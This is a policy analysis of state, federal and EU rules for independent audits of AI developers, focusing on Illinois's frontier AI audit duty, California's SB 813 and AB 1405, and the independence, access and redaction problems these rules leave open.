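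The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Each company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks of internal use. The auditor checks whether the company met these requirements.

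The company therefore sets much of the standard it is audited against. Suppose one developer's framework requires it to stop using a model internally if monitoring software misses more than 1% of test attacks, while another's sets the limit at 20%. Both could pass the audit by keeping to their own limits. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish a justification within 30 days, so outsiders would notice if it raised the limit from 1% to 20%, but they could do little about a limit that was lax from the start. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked the government to set binding safety standards instead of leaving this to companies.

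The audit covers only the section of the law that contains the framework duties. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section. An auditor may examine how a company's framework deals with incidents, but does not have to check whether the company reported each one.

Under the independence rules, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make the fee depend on the result. Shares would clearly count as a financial interest, but a consulting contract might not, so a firm could conceivably help write a framework and then audit it. The requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards" may prevent this, because accountants would take the phrase to mean their own professional rules, including those on independence. However, the Illinois General Assembly did not specify whether it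 meant those rules or whatever standards AI auditors come to accept.

The law has no cooling-off period and no limit on how many years one firm may audit the same developer, but it requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that this disclosure will not help readers much, because people underestimate their own bias.

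No state body approves the auditor in advance. The auditor needs experience in "employing or contracting with" experts on the safety of frontier models, so an accountancy firm that subcontracts to such experts could qualify.

The company must give auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Such limits protect secrets, but they could also leave the auditor with thin working papers, and working papers are the kind of record that exposed the sham audits at BF Borgers. The access clause mentions materials but not staff or models, so an auditor who wanted to interview the safety team or test a model would have to argue that the clause covered this too.

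### Who sees the Illinois report, and what follows

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, and the auditor has no formal role in that decision. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

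DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The law's wording supports this, since it gives officials access on request "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

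Without a right to the full text, an official who sees only the redacted copy cannot tell whether a paragraph was blacked out to protect a trade secret or to hide a damaging finding. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators get the full text.

A negative audit report does not stop the company from releasing or using a model, and the law does not require the company to follow the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can sue a company that has not followed its own framework, and the audit could supply evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

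The same maximum fine applies to a company that has no audit. A developer expecting a terrible report might prefer to pay the fine, but it could not easily hide the missing audit. Large frontier developers must register with the emergency management agency from January 2027, and the agency will publish a list of those that have registered. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the published audits, a comparison that is impossible in New York City.

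The first reports may be slow to appear. The text of the law also starts the framework duty on 1 January 2028, although DLA Piper mentions a 2028 start only for the audits. An auditor who began work that day would therefore have little compliance to examine. The law also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the 30 days for publication begin only when the developer receives the report.

### California: rules for auditors without a duty to be audited

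CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on the same day in September. The enacted texts are on CalMatters' bill tracker, under *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

California's SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organization" (IVO) for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose the status. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO's operations and management are independent of that company.

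The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, describes an earlier version of the law. In that version, a seven-member commission would have written two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and one for safety well beyond it. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two levels. Applicants instead propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must consider existing standards when it draws up its criteria. California could therefore designate two verifiers that judge the same model by different benchmarks and methods.

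The legislature also weakened the legal benefit of being assessed. In an early version, a developer sued over harm from a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence. A later version would have had courts presume that the developer took reasonable care unless proven otherwise. Under the final text, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Companies therefore have less reason to volunteer for an assessment, but they also have less to gain from seeking out a lenient one.

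AB 1405 applies to a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted definition covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of a company's own promises would probably fall outside it, as would many audits against ISO/IEC 42001. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which supported the laws, describes the requirement more broadly, as a ban on any unregistered AI audit.

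Auditors register by paying a fee and supplying information, with no examination. They must list their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They must also print their registration number on their advertising. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but customers who see an official number in an advertisement may never visit the website.

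Auditors must follow widely recognised standards where appropriate ones exist. Their reports must describe anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. Casper and colleagues made similar recommendations.

However, AB 1405 guarantees the report only to the auditee. A Californian audit will give others assurance only if the auditee shares the report or another law requires its publication.

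AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence requirements if they comply with their own profession's rules, and complaints about them that the agency upholds go to the state's accountancy board. This avoids duplication, but it may put a large share of the market outside the agency's control, since accountancy firms already dominate audits under the Digital Services Act.

### Advice on fixes and jobs with the auditee

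Both states ask auditors to give some of the help that ForHumanity leaves to pre-audit providers. In Illinois, the report must include any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes. In California, the auditor must, "if appropriate", describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency.

AB 1405 also bars an auditor from judging its own work, including any system, process or control that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee. The two rules can conflict. Suppose an auditor finds that the hiring-software company did not test version 4 for bias. An auditor that recommends testing every new version before release would hardly be designing a control. But if the auditor specifies which groups to compare, how to treat missing data and what ratio to accept, and the company copies this into its procedures, the auditor would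 be examining its own design in next year's audit.

The words "if appropriate" allow auditors to name the missing control and leave the details to the company or its consultant, which should also satisfy ISO/IEC 42006. California's agency may adopt further professional standards, which would help auditors if they specified where describing a fix becomes designing it.

AB 1405's ban on self-review improves on ForHumanity's 12-month rule because the ban never expires. A consultancy that designed the hiring company's bias test could not audit that test even ten years later. Illinois law has no equivalent ban unless the auditing standards it refers to include one.

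The enacted version of AB 1405 has weaker employment rules than earlier versions, which CalMatters also reproduces. The earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the 12 months before it. The enacted law drops the first rule and keeps only part of the second. For 12 months, an audit firm may not assign someone to audit work for which that person had material responsibility at the auditee. An individual may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit, but may do so as soon as their part in it ends.

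A year's ban would have severely limited specialists' job options in a field with few employers, and might have discouraged some from becoming auditors. But anyone who hopes to work for a company has an incentive not to annoy it, and a ban that ends with the audit barely weakens that incentive.

### The EU AI Act: mostly self-assessment

The AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company puts a high-risk system on the market. Under Article 43, a company that makes hiring software does this assessment itself, by checking its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. The same applies to most other stand-alone high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets credit. Nobody independent takes part, so this is not an audit in the ordinary sense, and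 the CE mark does not mean that an outsider has examined the software.

Other providers need a *notified body*, an assessor that a national authority has approved. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Most of those standards are unfinished, which makes outside assessment more likely for these systems. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the law on that product determines whether a notified body takes part.

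Notified bodies have stronger powers than Illinois's auditors. They can examine the data a provider used to train and test a system, and run their own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy them. If all other reasonable means have failed, they can demand access to the model and its parameters. They may not design or sell such systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. If a notified body refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system.

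The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, but the Act makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. A provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies tell each other about refusals. A public supervisory authority replaces the notified body for biometric systems meant for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions.

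The Digital Omnibus has postponed all these duties to December 2027 or later. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them in August 2026.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

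The second exception lets developers go without evaluators when too few are available. In a position statement, interface, a European think tank, calls on the Commission's AI Office to accredit independent assessors, and on both the Office and national governments to fund the market for them. Accreditation would also make it harder for developers to claim that they found nobody qualified.

### Virginia and Washington

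Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent verifiers and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027, but the commission could still advise against licensing. DLA Piper more cautiously describes a related Virginia measure, SB 384, as a study of whether such a scheme is feasible and what effect it would have.

Congress has considered several designs for independent audits but passed none. In June 2026, a draft of the Great American AI Act proposed that large frontier developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. Verifiers would have had access to staff as well as records. A federal centre would have received the results, referred possible violations to the attorney general and disciplined verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would set uniform national standards for independent audits,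 among other things, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September.

By 4 December, there were three main proposals, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws:

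- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The White House may get results sooner. Hashim and colleagues also reported that its SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A company can meet that deadline before any audit takes place, so the terms of the contracts will matter more than the date.

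### Arguments over compulsory audits

The most common objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. California's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups went further in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with neither standard procedures nor rules of conduct for auditors.

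California legislators had already tried several times to require audits. An early version of the state's 2025 frontier AI law would have made developers hire an auditor every year, as Illinois now does, and bills on chatbots and health software contained similar clauses that did not become law. The committee concluded from the trade groups' letter that the main obstacle was the lack of rules for auditors, which SB 813 and AB 1405 were meant to supply. The committee may have trusted the letter too much, since industry groups have other reasons to oppose audits, and one such group, TechNet, went on to oppose SB 813 as well.

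Supporters reply that standards improve through use. In 2024 Anthropic argued that the way to learn what a testing regime should look like is to build a prototype and gather evidence. By June 2026, its chief executive wanted a system modeled on aviation, with compulsory testing and audits for frontier models and the power to block their release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a related case for California's frontier AI law, which requires disclosure but not audits. The report expresses the hope that such laws will produce the evidence that later policies need, and expects that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

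The strength of the objection depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor in Illinois can check whether a developer published its framework, sent its summaries to the state and ran the tests it promised, without settling the science of AI risk. The objection applies fully to an IVO in California that assesses how dangerous a model is. The audits that are feasible now are therefore worth requiring, but they will show more about whether companies do what they promised than about how dangerous their models are.

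A second worry is the shortage of auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, lists skills and access to information among the market's main problems. Frontier laws need few auditors, though, because they cover few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said it would focus on a "handful" of companies. But an audit firm with only five possible clients has a strong financial reason not to offend any of them, which strengthens the case for the pooled or government funding that Anthropic favours.

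TechNet also warned of conflicting state rules, citing a proposal for verifiers in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Existing laws partly address this problem. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal audit and reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. California's agency must, where practicable, let companies reuse audits they had done for similar requirements. DLA Piper sees the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as an emerging "de facto national standard". This applies to their disclosure duties, since only Illinois requires audits. ARI and its co-signatories want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would protect strong state laws but leave companies with some differences to manage.

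The hardest objection to answer is that a passed audit may make people feel safer than they should. A statement that a developer "substantially complied" with Illinois law doesn't show whether the developer's own thresholds are safe, but people who see only the headlines may miss the distinction. Supporters of audits sometimes encourage this mistake. Auditors usually give quarterly accounts only limited assurance, but the Transparency Coalition writes that financial auditing assures markets that the quarterly reports of Apple and IBM "are true". California requires a statement of the audit's limitations, which is a good remedy but helps only people who get to read the report.

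### What the laws take from earlier experience

Illinois and California, unlike the Gujarat trial, let the auditee choose and pay the auditor. Their ban on fees that depend on the result helps only modestly, because an auditor with a fixed fee still wants to be hired again. The EU takes the same approach for systems meant for private customers, but not for biometric systems meant for police and similar authorities. Among the federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act would most clearly end the auditor's dependence on the auditee, because it would use government evaluators.

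Illinois already has a mechanism that could keep developers from paying their auditors directly. Its emergency management agency charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering the law. If the agency collected audit fees in the same way and assigned the auditors itself, developers would still pay for the audits but could not reward a lenient firm with more work. Each assignment should last several years, because auditors would need months to learn how a frontier developer works.

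None of the laws requires random back-checks. California's agency may investigate a registered auditor after a complaint, but New York City's experience suggests that it will receive few complaints, especially if only the auditee has read the report. A second examiner could easily recheck much of what Illinois auditors examine, such as whether the company ran a promised test before a release. The developer's power to restrict notes and copies could hinder this, unless the second examiner also had access to the company's records.

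The laws also do little to protect an auditor who reports problems. A developer in Illinois could replace its auditor after one critical report, as X did under the Digital Services Act, and would not have to give a reason. The report must list the people who carried out the audit, so outsiders should be able to notice a change unless the developer redacts the names.

Some of these rules can change before many audits have taken place. California's agency can add independence rules by regulation, and these might include a waiting period before auditors join a company they have audited. Starting in January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. By then it may have seen the first audits, though perhaps only in redacted form.
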